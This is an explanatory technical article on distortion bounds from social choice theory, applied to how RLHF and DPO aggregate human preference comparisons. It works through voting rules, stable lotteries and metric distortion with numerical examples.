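# How much welfare is lost when AI is trained on rankings and comparisons: distortion bounds for aggregating human feedback

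## What does distortion measure, and why apply it to human feedback?

Distortion is a measure from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. When a decision is based only on which options people prefer, and not on how strongly they prefer them, the group may end up with lower average welfare than it could have had. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare the group actually gets. Computer scientists developed the measure for voting and have since applied it to AI language models, because developers train these models on similar information about which of two answers people prefer.

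Training on comparisons can lose welfare because comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose a model can give response A or B, the choice affects 100 people, and each response has a value to each person between 0 and 1. For 51 of them, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5. For the other 49, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.9. The average value is 0.51 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.355 for A and 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.696 for B. B is nearly twice as good for this population, yet A wins a majority vote by 51 to 49. A different way of counting the votes would not help, because the ballots would be the same if the 51 had strong preferences and the 49 hardly cared, and in that case A would be the right choice.

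The score from 0 to 1 is a person's *utility* for a response, and the mean utility across the population is the response's *average welfare*. Votes, rankings and pairwise comparisons are all *ordinal feedback* because they show which response a person prefers but not by how much. A rule turns ordinal feedback into a response or a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over responses. Lotteries matter here because a language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A lottery's average welfare is the probability-weighted mean of its responses' average welfare.

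Write W(x) for the average welfare of response x, and W(f) for the average welfare of whatever rule f selects. The distortion of f is

dist(f) = worst case of [ maxₓ W(x) / W(f) ],

where the worst case ranges over all sets of rankings or comparisons and all utilities that could lie behind them. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best response. A distortion of 4 means that for some population it delivers only a quarter of the welfare on offer. In the example the ratio is 0.696 / 0.355, or about 1.96. That is the loss for one population, so the distortion of majority voting is at least that large.

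Asking people for their utilities could avoid the problem. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012), give the usual reason not to, which is that people find it hard to put numbers on options and much easier to compare them. They also note that the approach assumes that people have utilities, that these can be compared across people, and that the goal is to maximise their sum. They grant that these assumptions do not hold in every collective decision.

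### Why utilities need a common scale

The formula so far allows one person's utilities to be a million times larger than everyone else's. Suppose each of m responses is somebody's favourite. Any lottery gives some response a probability of at most 1/m, and the person who ranks that response first may value it so highly that nobody else's utility matters. Boutilier and colleagues use this argument to show that, without limits on utilities, even a lottery cannot guarantee a distortion of smaller order than m. Rules that always return a single response do worse. As Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) point out in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, the distortion of such rules has no upper limit without some assumption on utilities, and with many voters the best lottery picks a winner uniformly at random. Because that lottery ignores the rankings, distortion without such an assumption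 is no use for comparing voting rules.

The usual remedy is to require each person's utilities to sum to 1, which gives everyone the same number of points to spread over the responses. In the vote of 51 to 49, a person who prefers A must give it at least 0.5 under this "unit-sum" scale. The worst case for A is therefore that 51 people value both responses at 0.5 and 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. The averages are then 0.255 for A and 0.745 for B, a ratio of 2.92. With an even split, the ratio is exactly 3. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field's first fifteen years, opens with this example. A common alternative is the "unit-range" scale, in which each person's favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0.

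Much of the work on AI training uses a weaker condition. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, require only that every utility lie between 0 and 1. This limits each person's influence but does not bound the ratio when people vote without error. If the 51 value both responses at 0.01, and the 49 value B at 1 and A at 0, the ratio is about 97, and it grows without limit as the 51's utilities shrink towards zero. The weaker condition is enough for Gölz and colleagues because they also assume that people choose with some randomness. People who barely care then choose almost at random, so this population would not produce a majority for A.

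*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Haris Aziz, 2019) gives several reasons to accept these scales. A common scale resembles one person, one vote, and it removes the incentive to exaggerate. Aziz also acknowledges that researchers adopt it partly because they can prove little without it. His most interesting argument applies even if utilities aren't comparable between people. If an outcome achieves at least a third of the maximum total welfare on the common scale, no other outcome can give every person at least three times as much utility and someone more than that, because its total would exceed the maximum. This conclusion compares each person's utility only with their own utility under another outcome, so it remains true however anyone's utilities are rescaled.

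### Five voting rules on one set of rankings

Ordinal feedback leaves room for many rules, and they can disagree sharply. Suppose 100 people rank three responses:

- 40 rank A first, then B, then C;
- 35 rank B first, then C, then A;
- 25 rank C first, then A, then B.

Although each person ranks the options consistently, the majority preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The table shows the results of applying five standard rules to these rankings. Its last column gives the largest possible ratio of the best available welfare to the welfare the rule delivers, over all utilities that fit the rankings and sum to 1 for each person. Utilities that tie two options count as fitting either order.

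| Rule | How it selects | Result here | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | the response with the most first places | A | 4.2 |
| Borda | the response with the highest average win rate against the others | B (55%, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C) | 5.5 |
| Copeland | the response that wins the most pairwise majority contests | three-way tie, broken at random | 1.9 |
| Random dictator | the favourite of one person drawn at random | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | 1.9 |
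| Maximal lottery | a lottery that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise comparisons | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 2.2 |

The figure for Borda arises when the 40 care only about A, the 35 value all three responses at 1/3, and the 25 split their point equally between C and A. The average welfare of A is then 0.40 + 0.35/3 + 0.25/2 = 0.642. For B, the Borda winner, it is 0.35/3 = 0.117, so the ratio is 5.5.

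A leads B by 30 points, B leads C by 50 and C leads A by 20. The maximal lottery draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Against A, it loses by 30 points when it draws B and wins by 20 when it draws C, so its average margin is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0. Its average margin is also zero against B and against C, so none of the three beats the lottery or loses to it on average.

The three randomised results do better on these rankings because any set of utilities that makes one response look terrible must make another look good, and a lottery gives some probability to both. This comparison doesn't settle which rules have lower distortion, since a rule's distortion also depends on the worst set of rankings it can be given, and these rankings may not be the worst for any of the five.

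### How comparisons train a language model

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early example, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked alternative outputs for prompts from a set of about 33,000. The researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. They then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

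Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. A person with utilities u prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The *inverse temperature* β sets how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and at very large β people almost always choose the response they value more. At β = 5, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.1 picks the better one 62% of the time, rising to 98% if the difference is 0.8.

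RLHF then proceeds as if a single Bradley–Terry chooser had produced all the data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the procedure in formulas. Training looks for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood), which means maximising the sum of

log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

over all recorded comparisons. The next stage trains the policy π to maximise

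average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over responses x drawn from π. The weight λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Gölz and colleagues instead use a *KL limit*, a cap on the divergence, and prove that a policy that is optimal under a given penalty is also optimal under some cap, and vice versa.

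*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. The best policy for a given reward has a known form: π(x) is proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ). Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood leaves a formula that contains only the policy, and a developer can train the language model on it directly. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF but optimises the same objective using the same comparisons. In the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse, the two methods have the same distortion.

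### Why one reward model is already a voting rule

Fitting one reward function makes sense if annotators share a standard and differ only by random error. When their standards differ, fitting one function means resolving the disagreement somehow. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes reward modelling in that situation as preference aggregation. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons at once.

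The three rankings above give an example of this mythical user. Suppose developers collect a very large number of error-free comparisons from those 100 people, with each pair compared equally often. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, and only the differences between them matter. With these rewards, the model predicts that A beats B in 48% of comparisons, B beats C in 58% and C beats A in 43%. The true figures are 65%, 75% and 60%. No set of rewards could do much better, because rewards put the responses in a single order, while majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

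The fit does get each response's average win rate right. At the maximum of the likelihood, a slight change in r(x) brings no gain, which is true exactly when the predicted win rate of x, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one. That average is the *Borda score*, with opponents drawn from the distribution that developers used to choose comparisons. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score. In the example, they rank B first, as Borda did. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and observed averages back to Ernst Zermelo.

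Developers can change the rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems first reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice and treat the minority as noise. Fitting rewards to those majority choices ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is Copeland's rule. Both results assume unlimited data and that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model scores all responses with one shared set of parameters, and the survey describes constructed cases in which such a model ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers.

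So any method that combines people's preferences must use an aggregation rule, and RLHF builds that choice into a statistical procedure. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Even within such a group, the comparisons do not determine how much welfare is lost under the rule.

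### From elections to alignment

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein defined distortion in 2006 with software agents in mind. Such agents can often calculate exact utilities, but they lose that detail when they vote. In 2012, Boutilier and colleagues considered human voters. They extended the definition from single winners to lotteries and asked which rule has the lowest distortion, whereas earlier work had mostly measured existing rules. They called the worst-case model the least practical of the three in their paper. The other two assume that the distribution of utilities is known or can be sampled.

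In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) proposed using distortion to study preference training and explained why the definition does not carry over directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, a fixed set of voters and ballots that usually cover every candidate. Distortion research also assumes that voters report their rankings without error. In RLHF, the possible responses are practically endless, each annotator sees only a few, and the standard model treats choices as random. Dai and Fleisig suggested averaging over that randomness and taking the worst case over whatever the comparisons do not reveal. In one of their examples, a person prefers longer answers and answers free of gender stereotypes, but cares far more about avoiding the stereotypes.

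Gölz and colleagues gave what they describe as the first systematic analysis. Their model fixes one prompt and a finite set of responses. Each set of comparisons, which may contain only one, comes from a new user who has their own utilities and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons goes to infinity, so any remaining loss is not due to a small sample. They compare the trained policy with the best policy inside the same KL limit, so a method is not penalized for welfare that the limit puts out of reach. They take the worst case over all populations, reference policies and KL limits. Because the analysis treats each prompt separately, it leaves out the welfare a deployed system can also lose when a reward model makes mistakes on prompts unlike those in its training data.

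## How much can be lost when people report exact rankings?

The earliest distortion results assume that each person's utilities sum to 1 and that everyone ranks all m responses without error. Under these assumptions, the worst-case loss grows with the number of responses, at a rate that depends on the rule used to combine the rankings. A distortion is "of order m²" if, for large m, it lies between two fixed positive multiples of m².

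| Rule | Distortion | Growth if m becomes 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, Copeland, maximal lottery | no upper limit | – |
| Plurality (the best order for any rule that picks a single winner) | order m² | 10,000-fold |
| Random dictator | order m^1.5 | 1,000-fold |
| Uniform random choice, ignoring the rankings | order m | 100-fold |
| Stable lottery rule (the best order for any rule) | order √m | 10-fold |

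### Why picking a single winner can cost a factor of m²

Plurality limits how much welfare can be lost, because a person with one point to spread over m responses must give their favourite at least 1/m. At least 1/m of people rank the plurality winner first, so its average welfare is at least 1/m × 1/m = 1/m². No response can have an average welfare above 1, so the ratio of the best response's average welfare to the winner's is at most m².

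The loss can get within a constant factor of that limit. Suppose 100 people rank five responses:

- 24 rank A first;
- 19 rank B first, 19 rank C first, 19 rank D first and 19 rank E first;
- everyone whose favourite is C, D or E ranks B second.

A wins under plurality. Suppose A's 24 supporters are indifferent and value every response at 0.2, while B's 19 supporters give B their whole point. The 57 supporters of C, D and E split their point equally between their favourite and B. A's average welfare is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, while B's is 0.19 + 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.523, which is 10.9 times as much. With m responses, A can win with barely more than a 1/m share of first places, from supporters who value it at only 1/m, while B still gets about half a point from almost everyone. The ratio therefore grows like m²/2 as m increases.

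A rule that took second places into account would have chosen B. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a set of rankings that defeats every single-winner rule, because it splits the second places as well. With six responses and 100 people, it looks like this:

- 25 rank A first and E second;
- 25 rank B first and E second;
- 25 rank C first and F second;
- 25 rank D first and F second.

If a rule picks E or F, everyone may care only about their favourite, so the chosen response is worth nothing to anybody and the ratio is infinite. If a rule picks A, A's supporters may be indifferent, B's supporters may care only about B, and the other 50 may split their point between their favourite and F. Then A has an average welfare of 0.25/6 = 0.042 and F has 0.25 + 0.042 = 0.292, a ratio of 7. By symmetry, the ratio can be just as high if the rule picks B, C or D. With m responses arranged in this way,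 the ratio is m(m − 2)/4 + 1, so no single-winner rule can guarantee a ratio below order m².

### Why Borda and Copeland have no guarantee at all

Suppose 99 people rank four responses:

- 33 rank A first, then X, B and C;
- 33 rank B first, then X, C and A;
- 33 rank C first, then X, A and B.

X beats each of the others by 66 votes to 33, so Copeland's rule picks it. Borda's rule also picks X, since X wins 67% of its comparisons and the others win 44% each. The maximal lottery puts all its probability on X because any other lottery would lose to X. But if everyone cares only about their favourite, X has an average welfare of 0 and the others have 1/3 each. Even if each person gets a utility of 0.001 from X, each of the others has about 333 times its average welfare.

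X may well be a good choice, and it would be the best response by a wide margin if each person valued it almost as much as their favourite. But the unit-sum scale guarantees a minimum value only for each person's first choice, so their second choice could be worth nothing to them. Any single-winner rule with finite distortion must therefore reject X here, even if it is a good compromise.

First-place counts are also enough for a guarantee of order m². *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) describes a rule that discards the responses with too few first places and then applies another voting rule to the rest. If, for example, a response needs at least half the average number of first places to stay in, every remaining response has an average welfare of at least 1/(2m²). The distortion is then at most 2m², whether Borda, Copeland or any other rule makes the final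 choice.

### How much a lottery helps

Picking a response uniformly at random gives each person an average utility of 1/m, so the distortion is at most m. A rule that ignores the rankings therefore has a better guarantee than any rule that uses them to pick a single winner.

A lottery based on the rankings can have worse distortion than uniform choice. A random dictator, for example, picks the favourite of a randomly drawn person, and Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) proved in *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* that its distortion is of order m^1.5. An example with 10,000 responses and a very large population shows how this can happen. One response is S, and the others form three equal blocks.

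- 2.5% of people have favourites spread evenly over the first block. They all rank S second and split their point equally between S and their favourite.
- 97.5% have favourites spread evenly over the second block. They divide their point equally among their favourite and all the responses in the third block.

Nobody ranks S or anything in the third block first, so the random dictator never picks them, even though they hold nearly all the utility. The random dictator's average welfare is about 0.00000018, compared with 0.0125 for S. The ratio is about 70,000, whereas the ratio for uniform choice can never exceed 10,000.

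Boutilier and colleagues also proved a limit on what any lottery can achieve. They divided the population into √m equal camps, each with its own favourite response. With 100 responses, there are ten camps, each containing 10% of the people. Under any lottery, at least one camp's favourite has a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that members of this camp give their favourite the whole point and that everyone else values each response at 0.01. The favourite then has an average welfare of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and every other response has 0.009. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.019, so the ratio is at least 5.7. The rankings would be the same if a different camp had the strong preference, so no rule can use them to identify that camp. In general, the ratio is at least √m/2.

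### The stable lottery rule

For a decade nobody knew whether a rule could match this bound up to a constant factor. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) found one that does in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Their rule draws on research into electing representative committees.

Here a committee is a set of k responses, and n is the number of people who vote. A committee is *stable* if, for every response x outside it, fewer than n/k people prefer x to every member of the committee. A group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one of the k seats, so its members should not all prefer the same outside response to the whole committee. Some sets of rankings have no stable committee. A *stable lottery* is a probability distribution over committees such that, for every response x, the expected number of people who prefer x to every member of the committee is below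 n/k.

A stable lottery always exists. The proof uses a game in which a player chooses a lottery over committees and an opponent chooses x, trying to make as many people as possible prefer x to the committee. By the minimax theorem, the player can do as well by moving first as by moving second, so we can assume that the opponent moves first and announces the probabilities with which they will draw x. The player can then fill the committee with k independent draws from the same probabilities. This makes x and the committee's members k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so the chance that x is any given person's strict favourite among them is at most 1/(k + 1), which is less than 1/k, as the definition requires.

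The stable lottery rule sets k = √m. Half the time it draws a committee from the stable lottery and picks one of its members at random, and the other half it picks one of all m responses at random. To prove its guarantee, let x* be the response with the highest average welfare, W(x*).

1. If a person likes some member of the committee at least as much as x*, the committee's members together are worth at least as much to them as x* is. If not, the shortfall is at most 1, because no utility exceeds 1.
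2. On average over committees, fewer than 1/√m of people fall short. The members' average welfares therefore add up to at least W(x*) − 1/√m.
3. A randomly chosen member gets a 1/√m share of that sum, so this half of the rule delivers at least W(x*)/√m − 1/m.
4. The uniform half delivers 1/m, which cancels the subtracted term. The average of the two halves is at least W(x*)/(2√m).

The distortion is therefore at most 2√m, which is four times the lower bound. The same proof works for the unit-range scale, because it assumes only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each person's utilities sum to at least 1.

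In the example where Borda failed, there are four responses, so k = 2 and the threshold is 99/2 = 49.5 people. The committee of A and X is stable, since only 33 people prefer B to both members and only 33 prefer C to both. With this committee, the rule picks A and X with probability 3/8 each, and B and C with probability 1/8 each. When everyone cares only about their favourite, expected welfare is 5/8 × 1/3 = 0.208, against 0.333 for the best response. The ratio is therefore 1.6, whereas Borda's was infinite.

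Ebadian and colleagues explain that representation helps because a rule risks a large loss when it gives little weight to the responses that a large group ranks highly. That group may care a great deal while everyone else is indifferent. Unlike a single winner, a lottery can give some weight to every such group. For any given set of rankings, a linear program can find the lottery with the smallest worst-case ratio, and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) offers a faster version. Even that lottery has a worst-case ratio of at least √m/2 when the population splits into √m camps.

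These guarantees also assume that people rank honestly. Boutilier and colleagues earlier proposed a "harmonic" rule, which gives a response 1/j points each time someone ranks it j-th. Half the time the rule picks a response with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. Its distortion is of order √(m log m), slightly worse than √m, but nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking. No rule that prevents such gains can achieve a better order.

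### What growth with m means for language models

In an election, m might be 5 or 10, but for a language model it is the number of possible responses to a prompt. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step can produce about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. The stable lottery rule would then guarantee only about one part in 10^235 of the best average welfare. Ge and colleagues conclude that bounds depending on m have "little bite" in this setting.

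The lower bound doesn't show that losses on this scale occur in practice. It requires at least √m people, since every camp must have a member. With n people, a random dictator has a distortion of at most n, however many responses there are, because each person's favourite wins with probability at least 1/n. For a panel of 40 annotators, the distortion is therefore at most 40. But this bound covers only the welfare of those 40 people, and for a product with a billion users the bound is a billion.

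A developer could also keep m small by having people rank a few sampled responses. With nine candidates, the stable lottery rule guarantees at least a sixth of the average welfare that the best of the nine would give. But training is supposed to produce responses that weren't in the sample, and the guarantee doesn't compare against those.

The unit-sum scale is hard to defend when many responses are nearly identical. Someone who would be equally happy with any of 1,000 wordings of an answer can give each a utility of at most 0.001, while someone who insists on one exact wording can give it a utility of 1. The scale was meant to give people equal influence, but here the second person can have up to 1,000 times as much influence over a single response. Ge and colleagues point out that adding even one duplicate changes which utilities the scale allows and weakens any bound that depends on m.

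### Does the framework favour the wrong rule?

By the classical distortion measure, plurality is optimal among single-winner rules, while Borda and Copeland have infinite distortion. Few theorists would choose plurality on its merits, though. It ignores everything below first place, and it suffers from the *spoiler effect*, in which similar candidates split their supporters' votes and a less popular one wins. It can also fail to elect a candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, whereas Copeland's rule always elects such a candidate if there is one. Alipour and Goyal (2026) argue in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that such counterintuitive results have limited the framework's influence on the design of real voting systems.

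The complaint is fair. Plurality comes out ahead because, when each person's utilities for m options sum to 1, their first choice must be worth at least 1/m. A rule that ignores the ballots has an even better guarantee. But Boutilier and colleagues show that Borda gives the highest expected welfare of any rule if every utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected utility of a person's j-th choice is then (m + 1 − j)/(m + 1), which falls in equal steps from one rank to the next, as Borda's points do. Real utilities don't quite follow this pattern, but a population in which every second choice is worthless is no more realistic.

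One way to answer the complaint is to assume, as Gölz and colleagues do, that people choose with some randomness. Then people who see no difference between X and the responses below it won't all rank X second. Alipour and Goyal find that under such a model Borda and Copeland have bounds that don't depend on m, and that plurality does much worse than either.

Another approach is to assume more about the utilities. Ge and colleagues describe each response by d non-negative features that sum to 1, such as its relative emphasis on accuracy, brevity and warmth. Each person has d non-negative weights that also sum to 1, and their utility for a response is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The responses must be varied enough that some mixture of their features matches each person's weights. The best lottery rule then has a distortion of order √d, and the best single-winner rule has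 a distortion between order d² and order d³. These bounds don't depend on the number of responses, so adding duplicates no longer raises them.

The single-winner rule picks the highest-scoring response for each feature, then holds a plurality vote among these finalists. Each person puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the finalist for that feature must score at least 1/d on it, so everyone values their favourite finalist at 1/d² or more. The winner gets at least a 1/d share of the votes, so average welfare is at least 1/d³.

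This removes the dependence on m, but Borda and Copeland still perform badly. The unit-sum setting is the special case in which every response has its own feature, so the rankings that caused both rules to fail there are still possible. The bounds are useful only if people's disagreements depend on a few features, since √d is 64 with 4,096 of them. Copeland's rule does much better under a different assumption, that people and responses are points in a common space and people prefer the responses closest to them.

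## Does the loss shrink if people and responses lie in a common space?

Political scientists often model voters and candidates as points in a space of opinions, where voters prefer the candidates closest to them. *Metric distortion* uses this model to measure the loss from ordinal feedback. Every person and every response has a position, and the distance d(v, x) measures how bad response x is for person v. People rank responses from nearest to farthest, and a rule has to select a response without knowing the positions. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio between people's average distance to the response it selects and the lowest average distance to any response, so a distortion of 1 is still perfect.

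The space can have any number of dimensions. Distances only have to be non-negative, be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. These conditions are enough for several rules to have a distortion that does not grow with the number of responses.

### How the triangle inequality limits the loss

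Suppose 51 people prefer A to B and 49 prefer B to A. If the 51 are nearly indifferent, at distance 0 from A and 0.001 from B, then by the triangle inequality A and B are at most 0.001 apart. The 49 therefore cannot find A more than 0.001 worse than B. Without the triangle inequality, the 49 could be at distance 1 from A and 0 from B, and A's average distance from people would be about 960 times B's.

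More generally, suppose a share p of people prefer x to y. For each of them, d(x, y) ≤ d(v, x) + d(v, y) ≤ 2d(v, y), so y costs them at least half the distance between the two responses. The average cost of y is then at least p · d(x, y)/2. Switching from y to x costs these people nothing extra, and it costs everyone else at most d(x, y) more. It follows that

average cost of x ≤ (2/p − 1) × average cost of y.

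If at least half of the people prefer a response to the best one, its average distance from people is at most three times that of the best. If at least two-thirds prefer it, its average distance is at most twice that of the best. In the earlier example, where all 99 people ranked X second, X beat every other response by 66 to 33 but could still be worth nothing to anyone on the unit-sum scale. In a common space, its average distance is at most twice that of the best response.

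With only two responses, a rule that picks a single winner does no better than on the unit-sum scale. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, gives the standard example. Put A at 0 and B at 2 on a line, and let half of the people prefer each. Two arrangements fit these preferences, if ties count as fitting either order:

- A's supporters are at 0 and B's are at 1, so the average cost is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B.
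- A's supporters are at 1 and B's are at 2, so the average cost is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

Whichever response a rule picks, its cost may be three times the other's. Tossing a coin gives an expected cost of 1 in both arrangements, which is twice the minimum, and any other lottery has a higher expected cost in one of them. Every single-winner rule therefore has a distortion of at least 3, and every lottery rule has a distortion of at least 2.

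### Reaching 3 with vetoes

A response that wins every pairwise majority contest has a distortion of at most 3, but there may be no such response. Copeland's rule always selects a response, and its distortion is 5. Researchers conjectured in 2015 that some rule achieves 3, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found one in 2020. In 2022, Kizilkaya and Kempe published *Plurality Veto*, a much simpler rule with the same guarantee.

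Each response starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. People then take turns removing one point each from their least favourite response among those that still have points. The response that loses the last point wins. In the earlier population, 40 people rank the responses A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A and 25 rank them C, A, B. If the groups go in that order, the 40 remove all 25 of C's points and 15 of B's. The 35 then remove 35 points from A, leaving A with 5 and B with 20. The last 25 prefer A to B, so they remove B's 20 points and then A's last 5, and A wins.

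The proof that the distortion is at most 3 pairs people up. When person v removes a point, that point came from some person u who ranked the response first. Call that response top(u). The winner w still had points at that moment, so v likes w at least as much as top(u). If o is the best response, then

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, top(u)) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, top(u)) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

Each person removes one point and gives one, so averaging over all pairs shows that w's average distance from people is at most three times o's.

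One drawback is that the winner can depend on the order in which people vote. Kizilkaya and Kempe fixed this in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) by having everyone veto at the same time.

### Why half veto and half maximal lottery gives 5/2

A random dictator also has a distortion of at most 3, and for years no lottery rule had a better guarantee. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues lowered this bound to 2.753 in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023). In August 2026, Fabian Frank and Qilin Ye independently reached 5/2 with a rule that draws from a maximal lottery half the time and from a "veto lottery" the other half. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) gives a short proof.

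The veto lottery comes from the simultaneous version of Plurality Veto. Each response starts with a score equal to its share of first places. Everyone then lowers the score of their least favourite remaining response at the same steady rate, until the total score has fallen from 1 to 0. A response's probability is proportional to its average score during the process. For the population of 40, 35 and 25, the veto lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 40% and 16%, to the nearest percent. The maximal lottery gives them 50%, 20% and 30%, so the combined rule gives about 47%, 30% and 23%.

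To bound the distortion, let o be the best response. For any radius t, call a response near if it is within t of o, and far if it is not. The proof compares two quantities:

- r(t) is the share of people who rank some response above another that is more than t closer to o.
- ℓ(t) is the probability that a response drawn from the lottery is far and that a randomly chosen person ranks every near response above it.

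If many people's rankings conflict with the responses' distances from o, then r(t) is large and o itself must be far from people on average. If ℓ(t) is large, the lottery often draws responses that are much farther from people than o is.

1. Suppose person v ranks a above b. Then d(a, o) ≤ d(v, a) + d(v, o) ≤ d(v, b) + d(v, o) ≤ d(b, o) + 2d(v, o). The cost of o to v is therefore at least half of the amount by which a is farther from o than b is. Adding this up over people and radii shows that the average cost of o is at least ½∫r(t)dt.
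2. Suppose the lottery draws j, and v does not rank every near response above j. Then j is near, or v prefers it to some near response. In both cases, j costs v at most t more than o does. The lottery's average cost therefore exceeds that of o by at most ∫ℓ(t)dt.
3. If ℓ(t) ≤ γr(t) at every radius, steps 1 and 2 give a distortion of at most 1 + 2γ.
4. For the maximal lottery, ℓ(t) is at most ½, because o is near and a random person prefers o to a draw from the lottery at most half the time. Ye also uses a result of Charikar and colleagues that ℓ(t) is at most r(t).
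5. For the veto lottery, ℓ(t) is at most r(t)². Let z be the total score of the far responses. While a far response j still has a positive score, everyone who ranks all the near responses above j is lowering the score of a far response. The share of such people is therefore at most the rate at which z falls. This makes ℓ(t) at most twice the integral of z times its rate of fall, which equals the square of z's starting value. That starting value is the share of people whose favourite is far. All of them rank a far response above o, so r(t) counts them all.
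6. For the equal mixture, ℓ(t) is at most ½(r² + min(r, ½)), where r stands for r(t). This is never more than ¾r when r is between 0 and 1, so γ = ¾ and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × ¾ = 5/2.

Alone, each lottery guarantees no better than a distortion of 3. The maximal lottery's bound is weakest when r is at most ½, and the veto lottery's is weakest when r is close to 1, so mixing them helps in both cases. Ye also proves that no other mixture of the two has a lower distortion, even if the weights depend on the rankings.

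The next improvements came from generalising the maximal lottery. In a *stable k-lottery*, a random person prefers any given response to all of k independent draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1). With k = 1 this is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches a random dictator. It is closely related to the stable lottery over committees that gave the √m bound on the unit-sum scale. Shah chose k at random from 1, 2, 9 and 10, and obtained a bound of 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) showed that k = 2 and k = 3 both give 7/3, and proved a bound of 2.1248 for a broader family of rules. The main ideas of its analysis came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A proof in the proof-checking language Lean shows that the best distortion in this family is between 2.12465 and 2.12466. The best known lower limit for any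 lottery rule is 2.11264, so other lottery rules could improve on this family by at most about 0.012.

These lotteries may spread probability over many responses. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) proved in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that some lottery over only two responses always has a distortion below 3, though only barely. They also note that no such lottery can guarantee a distortion below 7/3.

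### What the available data allow

Copeland's rule and the maximal lottery need only pairwise data, but Plurality Veto, the veto lottery and stable k-lotteries with k above 1 need more. The table shows the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from different kinds of error-free data.

| Data | The rule selects | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's full ranking | a lottery | between 2.11264 and 2.12466 |
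| Everyone's full ranking | a single response | 3 |
| How often people rank each four responses in each order | a lottery | 11/5 |
| How often people rank each three responses in each order | a lottery | 7/3 |
| The win rate of each pair | a lottery | 3 |
| The win rate of each pair | a single response | between 3.1828 and 3.8284 |
| The majority's choice in each pair | a lottery | 4 |
| The majority's choice in each pair | a single response | 5 |

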